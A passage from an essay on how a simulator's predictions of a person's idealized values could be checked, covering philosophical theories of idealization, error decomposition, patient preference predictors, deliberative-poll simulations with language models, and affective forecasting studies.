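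Lack of money is harder to classify, because Miriam really does owe rent and isn't mistaken about it. Railton's advisor would know about the rent and would be advising her as someone who owes it, so he might well want her to want security. On Lewis's account, Miriam would vividly imagine various lives, including one with money in the bank, and might find that she values independence more than her present answers suggest. On Yudkowsky's, it also matters whether she wants her fear of eviction to count. She may also have stopped wanting things because she can't afford them, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. All of these theorists could deny that her present ranking is the final standard and still disagree about what should replace it.

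A developer who sets out to "correct for lack of money" could therefore either remove the effect of worry on Miriam's thinking or give the simulated Miriam a larger income, which changes the life she is judging. If Ruth's simulator added income without her knowledge, it would output the values of a well-off parent, and she might not become one.

### Telling insight from error

The main objection is that if no observation can contradict an idealized standard, nobody can tell an insight from a mistake. Suppose the simulator's idealized Miriam ranks tradition first, but the real Miriam and everyone who knows her disagree. The company could dismiss them as tired or misinformed, just as it could explain away Ruth's answer. Yudkowsky recognises this danger, pointing out that someone could give the name "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes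 its waving leaves.

Lewis denied that what we would value under ideal conditions could turn out not to be valuable. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, quotes his remark that "no such possibility exists" and his request for a detailed counterexample. One of her challenges is the case of a person who cares about having spotless surroundings but doubts that this is of great value. Even if Lewis is right about what values are, a simulator could still miscalculate what Miriam would value under ideal conditions.

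Defenders can look for other signs that an idealization has gone wrong, such as incoherence. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for extrapolations that are unpredictable or random, and "muddle" for those that contradict themselves. When there is too much of either, his AI is supposed to stop and call a programmer, or shut down safely, instead of guessing. This check would catch a simulator that gave Miriam a new top value whenever somebody reworded her diary, but it would miss one that put tradition first for every customer. Arbital also warns against trying a dozen definitions until one gives acceptable results, because the first to pass would probably still have flaws, all of them hidden.

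Another check is to explain the result to the real person and see whether she endorses it. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation "short distance" if the person would readily agree once it was explained. A medium-distance one would take extended education and argument, and a long-distance one would be incomprehensible to the person. He thinks people helping their friends should keep to short distances, and if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's answer is final. Rosati's own proposal, as Sobel describes it, also gives the actual person a say, by using idealizing conditions that people accept as authoritative when sober and aware.

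Endorsement is probably the best of these checks, because it can stop a company from overruling Miriam about her own life. But she may still reject a correct answer because she is exhausted, or accept a wrong one because the explanation was persuasive. Defenders who adopt this check also give up the strict form of their view, since they now let a real person's judgement count against an idealization.

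Defenders can also check whether procedures that work in different ways agree. Suppose two procedures each pick the correct top value out of ten 70 per cent of the time, and spread their mistakes evenly over the other nine. If their errors are independent, both are right 49 per cent of the time and both make the same mistake 1 per cent of the time, so when they agree, they are right 98 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they are still right only 70 per cent of the time when they agree. Two simulators that learned from the same books and surveys may be closer to always making the same mistakes than to having independent errors. The 70 per cent is an assumption, and nobody could measure it without already knowing people's idealized values.

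Arbital compares agreeing on an idealizing procedure to two scientists agreeing on an experimental method while disagreeing about the mass of the electron. This helps explain why people with different values might accept the same procedure, but it is less useful for validating one, because idealized values can't be measured the way an electron's mass can. Yudkowsky expected an attempt at extrapolation to fail visibly if it couldn't predict human moral judgements, but that would be only a partial test.

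### Whether one viewpoint can hold all the lives

All of these checks assume that Miriam has one set of idealized values to get right. David Sobel argued in a 1994 paper that a person may not. In crazy88 and the co-author's summary of his argument, some lives can be evaluated only by living them, and living one can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Sobel's own example is the first kiss. Someone who has already had many kisses can't experience another as a first kiss. Similarly, a simulated Ruth who has raised a son can't then find out what it is like to reach fifty without ever having had a child, because she would miss him.

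Sobel thinks the most plausible way around this is amnesia. The simulated Ruth lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering a life, from an outlook shaped by all the others, may be very different from living it, so she might still misjudge it. Sobel also suggests that the process could drive her insane, or that she might come to think the real, limited Ruth would be better off dead. gwern dismisses both suggestions as obvious anthropomorphism. Another problem is that Ruth's ideal self at 35 might disagree with her ideal self at 60, and choosing either seems arbitrary.

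Rosati also doubts that one person could accurately take in every life she might lead, and she questions why the informed self's verdict should have authority over the real person. Norlin's (1995) review of her paper reports her premise that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. According to Beaulieu (1997), Rosati objects that full-information accounts identify people with their current motivations, which may conflict with their ideals. For example, Ruth might wish that she cared less about her independence, and giving her more facts wouldn't necessarily take that wish into account. Beaulieu replies that such ideals are part of a person's motivations, so the theory can include them. Yudkowsky's condition that we be more the people we wished we were similarly takes ideals into account.

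If Sobel and Rosati are right about the competing viewpoints, there may be no single ranking that counts as Ruth's idealized values. A company then can't dismiss a mismatch between simulated and actual values by appealing to a single idealized answer, and would do better to report several answers and the conditions that produce each. Real parents have the same problem, since Miriam too has lived only one of the lives open to her.

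crazy88 and the co-author reply with a "parliament", an idea they adapt from Nick Bostrom. A computer simulates many versions of Ruth, from different starting times and along different paths, and some of them vote and trade with one another. None of them has to live every life, so nobody needs amnesia. However, the result can depend on who gets a seat. A parliament of six mothers and four childless women might put benevolence first, and one with the numbers reversed might put self-direction first. The co-authors acknowledge that choosing the members may need care, and that none of them could compare her own life with all the others.

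One could also ask less of the idealization. gwern rejects what he takes to be Sobel's premise that the judging system must never err, and cites Stephen Campbell's proposal to compare lives in pairs and accept a rough ranking. A commenter suggests that if some informed selves recommend one life and others another, the two lives may be incomparable. A partial ranking could still be useful to Ruth. If nearly every simulated version of her ranks benevolence above power, she needn't doubt that result because the versions disagree about everything else.

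crazy88 and the co-author also distinguish defining a person's good from finding out about it. A definition has to give a plausible answer in every case, while a method for finding out needs only reasonable accuracy. This is a good reply to Sobel, but it brings the validation problem back. To call a method reasonably accurate, its users need some idea of what it is accurate about and how close it gets.

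### Why a subjectivist should idealize at all

In a 2005 paper, David Enoch asked why subjectivists idealize. Sobel recounts his comparison with a watch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and there would be nothing to improve. Similarly, it makes sense to let Miriam rest before asking what is good for her if there is an independent fact that tired people tend to miss. But subjectivists think her desires create that fact, so they need some other reason not to use the desires she already has.

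Both answers create a problem for validation. If better conditions help Miriam detect an independent fact, someone has to show that her idealized values reflect that fact accurately. If her actual desires settle the matter, then her actual values are the standard after all, but it is still unclear whether that means her values now or those she had three years ago.

Sobel replies that the purpose of idealizing is to give people an accurate understanding of an option, what Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast", and then let their own desires respond to it. A desire that depends on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option as it really is. Researchers who want to know which ice cream someone likes best might similarly cleanse the person's palate between flavours, keep their hunger constant and vary the order, all without any view about which flavour the person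 should like best. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch does not accept that Sobel's reply solves the problem. Dale Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders have overlooked how much the role of idealization can vary within a subjectivist theory.

Sobel's answer is convincing when the flaw being corrected is ignorance, but it limits what else an idealizer may correct. Broken nights are part of what Ruth would be choosing, so a perfect forecast must include them. It may still be reasonable to ensure she is rested while she considers the forecast, just as the tasters should be equally hungry. A simulator that did not separate her tiredness while deciding from the tiredness of parenthood could leave the second out of the forecast and then report that she would love being a parent.

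His answer also makes it harder to set aside what real parents say. Miriam already knows a good deal of what a judge with a perfect forecast of her life would know about the past three years. Defenders of an idealization can plausibly discount her answers because she is exhausted. But if the idealization also contradicts parents who are well rested, financially secure and well informed, its defenders need to explain what those parents have got wrong.

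## The view that real outcomes test the simulator but not the idealization

Miriam's later answers can show whether a simulator predicted her correctly. They can't show what she would value if she had slept properly for a year. On the third view of the check, these are separate problems that need separate evidence, and a simulator should go through two stages:

1. Its makers simulate people under the conditions those people really met, including broken nights and unpaid rent, and score the output against what the people later say.
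2. If the simulator does well, its makers leave it alone and change only the conditions. They might let the simulated Miriam sleep eight hours a night, or tell her more about her situation, and then read off her values again.

The simulator must stay the same between the stages, because a good record applies only to the version that was tested. Comparing the two runs also shows what the idealization changed. Suppose a company reports that an idealized Miriam would put tradition first. If its simulator had predicted that she would put security first under her real conditions, she could ask which change of conditions moved tradition to the top. If it had predicted tradition first under her real conditions too, it was wrong about her, and the company couldn't attribute the mismatch to her tiredness.

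### Three sources of error

Suppose, unrealistically, that researchers could measure on a six-point scale how much Miriam would value self-direction under any conditions. The company has chosen "rested" as its idealized condition, but suppose the right condition is "rested and free of the fear of eviction".

| Conditions | Simulator's answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| Miriam's real ones | 3.1 | 3.0 |
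| Rested | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Rested and unafraid | Not run | 4.4 |

The company reports 3.3 when the right answer is 4.4, so it is 1.1 too low. That error has three parts:

- **Forecast error** is the simulator's error under real conditions, which is 3.1 − 3.0 = +0.1.
- **Transfer error** is the change in the simulator's error when the conditions change. Its error for the rested Miriam is 3.3 − 4.0 = −0.7, so the transfer error is −0.7 − 0.1 = −0.8.
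- **Choice error** comes from idealizing in the wrong way, and is 4.0 − 4.4 = −0.4.

They add up to −1.1. With S for the simulator's answer and V for the true one, the general formula is:

S(chosen) − V(right) = [S(real) − V(real)] + {[S(chosen) − V(chosen)] − [S(real) − V(real)]} + [V(chosen) − V(right)]

Questioning people three years later gives an estimate of only one term in the formula, V(real). With enough people, researchers can put a limit on the typical forecast error, but the other two errors could still be any size. If there is no single right way to idealize Miriam, as Sobel's and Rosati's arguments suggest, V(right) has no single value, and the company can only say which conditions it chose.

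Failing the first stage doesn't strictly prove that the idealized answers are wrong, because errors can cancel. A simulator might misjudge only how tiredness affects people, and do well once everyone is rested. But its makers would need other evidence to show that this is the case.

### Why accuracy might not transfer

The two-stage proposal assumes that a simulator that is accurate under real conditions will be about as accurate under idealized ones. This transfer assumption can easily fail if the simulator has learned only average patterns.

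Suppose the mothers in the training data fall into two groups. Those short of both sleep and money have an average self-direction score of 3.5, and those short of neither have an average of 4.5. Simulator A attributes the whole difference to sleep, and simulator B attributes it to money.

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Short of both | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Short of neither | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Rested, but behind with the rent | 4.5 | 3.5 |

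The two simulators differ by a whole point on what Miriam would value if she were rested, but they will tie in the first stage however many mothers of the same two kinds the researchers test. Testing a few dozen mothers who sleep well and owe rent might settle which simulator is right, and such mothers exist. The more ambitious idealizations can't be tested this way, because nobody has full information about every life open to them.

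### Patients who can no longer speak

Doctors already have to act on predictions they can't check directly. When a patient loses the capacity to decide about treatment, doctors in many countries ask a relative or another surrogate to choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard, known as substituted judgment, into a "counterfactual question" about what the patient would have decided and the normative claim that doctors should act on the answer. Accuracy figures are evidence only about the counterfactual question.

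Even that question has no observable answer. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) explains that a man in a coma after a stroke may have left no record of his wishes, and nobody can ask him now. If doctors withhold treatment and he dies, nobody can ask him later either. If he recovers, his answer may differ from the one he would have given before the stroke, and the illness may itself have been a transformative experience.

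Researchers therefore question people who are still competent. They describe a coma, ask each person whether they would want doctors to restart their heart, and separately ask the person's surrogate to predict the answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, pooled 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't help. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median agreement of 71 per cent, although some of the studies it covers linked discussion with better predictions.

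A crude rule can predict patients' treatment preferences about as well as a surrogate can. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) uses the rule that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, against 78.4 per cent for surrogates in the same scenarios, which were easier than most. But it uses no information about the individual, so it is wrong about everyone who would want to be kept alive in a permanent coma. Starke and Jox, whom Earp and colleagues quote, worry that even a language model trained on a patient's own writing could similarly fall back on the most common view in its original training data.

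The check on competent people also assumes that what holds for a healthy person imagining a coma holds for someone in one. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, concede that hypothetical answers may differ from real choices, partly because people like to give answers that others will approve of. In their 2026 review, they suggest getting closer to the target by studying people who are about to lose capacity, comparing predictions from earlier data with what these people say shortly beforehand and, where possible, after they recover. Nothing quite like this is available for Ruth's idealized values, because the man in the coma once had preferences he could have stated, but there has never been a fully informed Ruth to state hers.

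Some critics say that even proven accuracy would not amount to respect for the patient. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, denies that giving someone the "right" treatment is the same as respecting their autonomy. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, point out that writing an advance directive is making a decision, whereas a prediction, however accurate, is only evidence of what the person would probably prefer. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), who defend prediction, agree in their reply to Annoni, *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, that respect involves more than satisfying preferences. They argue that respect comes in degrees, and that following a patient's earlier values, even inferred ones, respects him more than relying solely on other people's judgement of his interests.

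That reply is fairly persuasive for someone in a coma, because he can't make the decision himself. It gives much less support for letting a simulator decide for Ruth, who is able to make her own decision.

### Holding out people and holding out kinds of event

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Starke and colleagues, describes the first patient preference predictor built with machine learning. The predictor used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The most accurate of its three versions reached 70.6 per cent accuracy, and all three did better than the participants' own partners.

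The researchers estimated accuracy by fivefold cross-validation. They divided the participants into five groups, trained the model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group once. The model was therefore always tested on people whose answers weren't in its training data, but that data included many other people's answers to the same question. Its score doesn't show how well it would predict people's wishes on other questions, such as whether they would want dialysis or a feeding tube. Earp and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that predictors built from population surveys are likely to be most accurate on the situations in those surveys. They hope that a model trained on a person's own writing would pick up the general structure of that person's preferences and apply it to new situations.

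Ruth's simulator could face either kind of test. Suppose its makers have data on people's values before and after marriages, redundancies, bereavements, serious illnesses and first births. They could hold out a fifth of the people and train on the rest. The training data would then include hundreds of other new parents, and the simulator could do quite well by predicting their average change. Alternatively, they could hold out every birth. The simulator would then have to predict how having a child changes someone's values from data on that person and on the other kinds of event.

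Holding out births is the harder test and is closer to the second stage, where the simulator has to handle conditions that nobody in its data has experienced. In the sleep and money example, the two simulators score the same when mothers are held out at random. If the data included people who are rested but in debt, holding out all of them would distinguish the simulators.

Holding out a kind of event isn't easy to do properly with a language model, which has been trained on countless accounts of parenthood. Removing births from the data the simulator's makers control doesn't remove what the model learned before they started. Sample size is also a problem, because a study with 20,000 people and five kinds of event provides only five tests of whether accuracy carries over to a new kind. Even passing all five would show only that the simulator's accuracy carries over from some real experiences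 to others, not that it carries over to full information.

### Deliberative polls as a partial test

Researchers can put real people into conditions that are somewhat better than usual and measure what happens. James Fishkin's deliberative polls do this for political opinions. The aim in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) is to find out what the public would think if it had time, balanced information and the chance to discuss an issue with different kinds of people. These conditions are close to a modest idealization and resemble two of Yudkowsky's, knowing more and developing one's views in company.

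The poll they report, America in One Room, brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters read arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, discussed them in groups of about 13 and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. They rated each proposal from 0 to 10 beforehand and again at the end. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions over about the same period, without the briefing or the discussions.

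Republicans and Democrats began at opposite extremes on 26 of the proposals. According to Stanford News, the parties moved closer together on 22 of these, and the change was statistically significant on 19. Fishkin said in Salon's *Civil discourse over "civil war"* (2019) that the control group "didn't change appreciably at all on the issues". So the weekend itself probably explains most of the movement, rather than the passage of time or the repeated questions.

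A poll like this could test both stages. Researchers would first check whether a simulator reproduces the voters' starting opinions and the control group's second set of answers. They would then add the briefing and discussions to the simulation and compare its output with the deliberators' answers on the last day. The first comparison measures forecast error, and the increase in error in the second estimates transfer error. Fishkin and colleagues designed their poll to study public opinion and don't propose this use, which is inferred from what the poll measures. Applying the result to Ruth requires a further inference from opinions about policy to personal values.

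The comparison should cover individuals as well as averages. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) examined two large online polls with control groups. For each question, it ranked people from the strongest opponent to the strongest supporter and measured how well that ranking held. The ranking held less well among the deliberators than in the control group on 97 per cent of the questions in one poll and 93 per cent in the other. A simulator that adds the same amount to everyone's score, like the one tested on Ana and the other four parents, would keep the ranking unchanged and miss this effect.

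Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, have come closest to running such a test. They used a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six language models they created 498 simulated citizens, giving each one the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real survey respondent. The simulated citizens answered the question, read short summaries of both sides, answered again, and then debated in groups of six. Among those who took a side, these percentages wanted to resume construction:

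| | At the start | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| Model closest at the start | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

Only the model in the second row began within the margin of error of the real panel. After its simulated citizens read the summaries, their support was about 25 points too low. GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash matched the panel after the information stage, but only because their support fell from a starting point that was too high, while the panel's rose slightly. Comparing the answers at that stage alone would have made both models look successful. After the discussions, none of the six models matched the panel.

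The simulated discussions also had little effect of their own. When Jang and colleagues reran the procedure without letting the simulated citizens see what the others had written, the final percentages differed by at most 9 points. All six models already had the information that the real panel had recommended resuming construction, and giving the plant a fictional name brought none of them more than 2 points closer to the panel.

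This is direct but limited evidence against taking transfer for granted. Five of the six models had already failed at the start, so only one could show a loss of accuracy as conditions improved. The simulation also used only five facts about each person, and it replaced a three-day session with experts and moderators with three rounds of debate. The poll's organisers didn't release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody could check whose answers had changed. A simulator with Ruth's diaries might do better, but its makers would have to show that it did.

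A simulator that reproduced every deliberative poll would still not reduce choice error, because the polls can't show that a weekend of balanced briefing is the right way to improve someone's judgement. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) does use the polls as a standard for judging whether chatbots influence people's opinions in a good way. In its experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six chatbots or, in the control group, chatted about travel. The average shifts in opinion after the policy conversations tended to be in the same direction as those in earlier polls on the same proposals.

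They defend the standard on the grounds that deliberation is a fair and informed procedure that people can accept without agreeing on where opinions should end up. They admit that a chatbot might sometimes improve on the poll it disagrees with, that someone has to choose what goes into the briefing, and that no choice is completely neutral. Whoever idealizes Ruth has to make the same kind of choice, such as what share of the parents she talks to should be people who regret having children.

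## How well people predict their own later feelings and values

Ruth can predict for herself what she will value after having a child, so a simulator would be of little use to her unless its predictions were better than hers. Psychologists have tested people's forecasts of their feelings much more than forecasts of their values, so most of the evidence on how accurate her prediction might be concerns happiness.

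### What an affective forecasting study measures

An affective forecast is a prediction of how one will feel after a future event. Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, divide it into four parts, and people can be right about some and wrong about others. Ruth might predict that:

- having a child will feel good rather than bad (valence);
- the feeling will be tenderness more than pride (the specific emotion);
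- it will be very strong (intensity);
- it will last for years (duration).

People usually predict correctly whether an event will make them feel good or bad. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in a shorter review also called *Affective Forecasting*, report that people are worse at predicting how intense their feelings will be and how long they will last. The most common mistake is the impact bias, overestimating how strongly or for how long an event will affect one's feelings. People also make the opposite mistake. For example, shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week.

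In a typical study, people imagine that an event has happened and rate how happy they would be in general some time afterwards. Researchers compare these forecasts with the ratings of people who have been through the event. Sometimes the same people give both ratings. Using two groups is quicker, because the event has already happened to one of them, but it can only show whether the forecasts are right on average.

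### Break-ups, tenure and an election

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reports six studies, three of them about real events in people's lives. In the first, students who had never been through a break-up predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and single students predicted how happy they would be six months into a relationship. The researchers compared these predictions with how happy students in those situations said they were.

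The second study concerned tenure, the permanent post that American universities grant or refuse assistant professors after some years. At the University of Texas, 33 assistant professors predicted how happy they would be over the ten years after each outcome. Another 67 academics, 20 of whom had failed to get tenure there, rated how happy they actually were. In the third study, people leaving a polling station in 1994 predicted how they would feel a month later if each candidate for governor won. The researchers telephoned them a month later to ask how they felt.

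All the ratings ran from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy):

| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Two months after a break-up | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Six months into a relationship | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Refused tenure, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Refused tenure, next five years | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| Given tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Given tenure, next five years | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| A month after one's candidate lost | 4.07 | 5.33 |
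| A month after one's candidate won | 4.90 | 4.40 |

The assistant professors expected a refusal to make them much less happy for five years, and they overestimated the effect. Only seven of the academics who replied were within five years of a refusal, so the average for that group is imprecise. The forecasts for the second five years were about right for both outcomes. Across the three studies, the average effect size for overestimating the impact of events, expressed as a correlation, was about .4 for bad events and between .02 and .12 for good ones.

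Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the studies of break-ups and tenure. People who would take a break-up very badly may avoid relationships or cling to the one they have, so those who have been through one may be those who mind least. Ruth would face the same problem if she compared her forecast with the answers of today's parents, many of whom chose to have children. The election study avoids this problem by following the same people, but the researchers reached only 25 of the 57 voters, and the article's text and table differ on whether 10 or 15 of them had backed the loser.

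### Focalism

One cause of the impact bias is focalism, which means concentrating on the event and forgetting everything else that will be going on. *Focalism* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2000) tested this on college football fans. About two months before a game, 27 students at the University of Virginia predicted how happy they would be in general on the days after it. Some first filled in a "diary" for a day shortly after the game, estimating how many hours they would spend on classes, meals, friends and so on.

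On a nine-point scale, students who hadn't filled in the diary predicted that they would be 1.43 points above their usual level the day after a win. Virginia won, and the next day they were 0.14 below their usual level. Students who had filled in the diary predicted a rise of only 0.08 and were 0.54 below. With so few students, the evidence that the diary reduced the error is fairly weak (p = .10 for the difference between the groups). An earlier study of 88 fans showed that the diary made forecasts more moderate, but it didn't measure how the fans later felt.

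The fans also overestimated how much they would think about football. When Wilson and colleagues asked students to list what had been on their minds on the Monday or Tuesday after a game, only 3 of the 283 answers mentioned it.

The diary might help Ruth less than it helped the fans. Their classes and meals would go on as usual whoever won, whereas a child would change most of the activities Ruth listed. She could remind herself that she will still have a job, friends and house repairs, but to fill in a diary for a Monday three years after a birth, she would have to predict a life she hasn't lived.

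People also seem to misjudge the effects of much larger changes. Coleman (2022), in *Affective forecasting*, describes a study of people on dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure. On a scale from −2 to +2, the patients' average mood was 0.7, compared with 0.8 for healthy people. The healthy people predicted that their mood would be −0.4 if they were patients. The patients predicted that theirs would be 1.2 if they were healthy, even though most of them had presumably been healthy once. Having lived in a condition may therefore not be enough to predict how returning to it would feel.

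### Immune neglect

People also recover from bad events faster than they expect. Wilson and Gilbert describe the process in four steps. A surprising event that matters to someone first holds their attention and then produces a strong feeling. They look for an explanation, and once they have one, the event seems more normal and they think about it less. When the event is bad, the explanation often includes excuses and consolations, such as deciding that a former partner was never suitable. Gilbert and Wilson call these defences the psychological immune system. People mostly don't notice these defences, so they fail to allow for them when predicting their feelings, an error called immune neglect.

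Gilbert and colleagues tested this by turning people down for a job. Female students answered interview questions over a microphone in the hope of earning $25. Half of them believed that one business student would decide alone, on the basis of questions with little relevance to the job. The others believed that three business students would hear clearly relevant answers, and would reject them only if all three independently agreed. Everyone then received a rejection. For the 39 women who had made forecasts, the changes from their starting happiness on a ten-point scale were:

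| | Forecast for ten minutes later | Actual, at once | Actual, ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected by one person | −1.90 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| Rejected by three people | −2.00 | −0.68 | −1.26 |

The women expected to feel equally bad in both cases. Ten minutes later, those with an easy excuse had completely recovered and the others had not. Focalism can't easily explain this, because nothing happened in those ten minutes to take their minds off the rejection. The evidence is limited, since the full statistical interaction was not significant (p = .18) and the finding depends on comparisons the researchers had planned in advance.

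Immune neglect would probably make Ruth overestimate how long a frightening winter in hospital would lower her mood. It could also affect her forecast of parenthood as a whole, because having a child is hard to reverse. Wilson and Gilbert report that people are often happier with choices they can't reverse, because they work harder to make the best of them, and that people don't foresee this. Shoppers, for example, pay extra for the right to return clothes that they would have liked better without it.

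### Whether the wording of the question creates the bias

Suppose a researcher asks Ruth to imagine that her candidate has lost an election and to predict how happy she will feel in general. Ruth may take this to mean how she will feel when she thinks about the result. A few days after the election, the researcher asks how happy she is in general, without mentioning the result. Her two answers will differ even if she knows herself perfectly, because she has answered two different questions.

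In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue that this misunderstanding inflates the impact bias. They distinguish it from focalism, in which people understand the question but get the answer wrong. In one of their studies, three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, 394 students with a clear preference in the race predicted how they would feel if Barack Obama won. Half predicted how happy they would feel in general, and half how happy they would feel about his winning. After he won, the researchers again divided each group at random, and asked some people how happy they felt in general and others how they felt about the result.

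Across Levine and colleagues' studies, people accurately predicted their feelings about an event. They overestimated only when they predicted their general happiness and later reported it without any mention of the event. Most had misread the general question in the way the researchers suspected, and clarifying it reduced the overestimate.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied mainly to the meta-analysis in the same article, objecting that it left out many studies that contradicted its claim, misclassified studies, merged conditions designed to have opposite effects and miscoded some results. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, answered that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded only the studies they disagreed with. These choices changed some of the figures substantially. For studies that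 asked people straight away how they felt about the event, Levine's team calculated an average overestimate of −0.01 standard deviations, and Wilson and Gilbert calculated 0.50. Levine's team maintained that, even with the disputed studies removed, asking a general question after a delay produced the largest overestimates.

The reply also contains a new experiment that is easier to interpret than the recoding. One group read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole story. Their average on a nine-point scale was 4.92. Other people read the full story and rated how they felt:

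- straight afterwards, 4.33;
- after two questions about how well written and absorbing it was, 3.41;
- after a two-minute neutral video, 2.93.

Most of the gap between people's predicted and actual feelings therefore appeared within minutes, as their attention moved elsewhere. The gap of 0.59 among those who answered immediately was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show the true gap was zero.

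Both sides can be largely right, because people seem to predict fairly well how they will feel about an event while they are thinking about it, but overestimate how much it will affect their general happiness. Ruth might correctly predict how she will feel when she holds her child and still be wrong about how she will feel on an ordinary day. *Using emotion to guide decisions* similarly reports that people forecast the intensity of their emotions more accurately than their frequency or duration. In one of its studies, medical students who forecast intensity more accurately were more satisfied with their hospital training programmes several months later.

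The literature may also make people look worse at forecasting than they are. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* notes that some studies find underestimates and others accurate forecasts. It adds that 66 per cent of the articles covered by two meta-analyses focused on inaccuracy, with words such as "error", "bias" and "failure" in their titles.

### Forecasts that are too extreme but in the right order

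Like the simulator that exaggerated five parents' changes but ranked them correctly, people who overestimate the effect of an event may still know who will feel it most. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* calls the gap between forecast and outcome absolute accuracy, and distinguishes it from relative accuracy, which researchers study with a correlation. In an invented example, five people predict how much their happiness will change after they lose their jobs:

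| | Forecast change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Farid | −1 | 0 |
| Grace | −2 | −1 |
| Hana | −3 | −0.5 |
| Ivan | −4 | −1.5 |
| Jo | −5 | −2 |
| Average | −3 | −1 |

On average, they expect three times the fall that occurs. The mean squared error of their forecasts is 4.7, compared with 1.5 for a forecast of no change for everyone. But the correlation between the forecast and actual changes is 0.90, so the forecasts are a very good guide to who will suffer most. If the researchers knew from an earlier group that people exaggerate threefold, they could divide each forecast by three, which would reduce the mean squared error to 0.12.

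Conversely, forecasts can be accurate on average even when individual forecasts are wrong. In the 1998 study, single students' forecasts of their happiness in a relationship were nearly right on average. But the averages could have matched just as well if the happier half of the students had predicted unhappiness and the other half had predicted happiness.

This matters for Ruth because she is choosing for herself. She could correct a general tendency to exaggerate if she knew its size, but no correction would help if her forecast contained no information about how she differs from other people.

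### Forecasts of transformative experiences

L. A. Paul claims that people can't work out beforehand what a transformative experience will be like for them. If so, we might expect their forecasts to be worse for such experiences than for ordinary ones. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, looked for this difference in the 84 studies that Levine's team collected for their meta-analysis. They counted an experience as transformative if it was new in kind and would influence the person's preferences. They excluded studies that asked about particular emotions instead of general happiness, and others that didn't fit either category.

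| | Transformative | Non-transformative |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 4 | 44 |
| Participants | 926 | 4,104 |
| Average error (Hedges's g) | 0.706 | 0.697 |

Hedges's g expresses the gap between forecasts and experience in standard deviations. The two averages are almost identical and not significantly different (p = .49). That doesn't show they are equal, so Mathony and Messerli also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is too small to matter. They set the limit at a standardised difference of 0.24, taken from research on treating depression, and the result fell well within it (p < .001). They conclude that Paul's main argument is mistaken, provided that forecasts of happiness are a fair measure of the ability she means.

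The equivalence test is much weaker evidence than its p-value implies. Its 2,367 degrees of freedom come from treating participants as independent observations, although everyone in a study shares the same event, wording and timing. If each study is counted once, the standard error of the difference, calculated from the published statistics, is roughly 0.17 instead of 0.013, which is larger than the equivalence limit of 0.10 on the same scale. Four studies are too few to show that the two kinds of forecast are equally accurate, though they give no sign that forecasts of transformative experiences are worse.

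The comparison also uses only the size of the average error. Mathony and Messerli note that most studies in this literature use separate groups of forecasters and experiencers, which can't show how well individuals predict their own reactions. Football fans might overestimate how strongly they will react to a defeat but still know which of them will take it hardest. People expecting a first child might overestimate their reactions just as much and have no idea which of them will love being parents. The average error would be the same for both groups, even though Paul's claim would be right about the parents.

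An error of 0.7 standard deviations is also fairly large. If the result holds, Ruth has no more reason to distrust her forecast of parenthood than her forecasts of more ordinary events, but she has some reason to distrust both.

### Whether happiness is a fair stand-in

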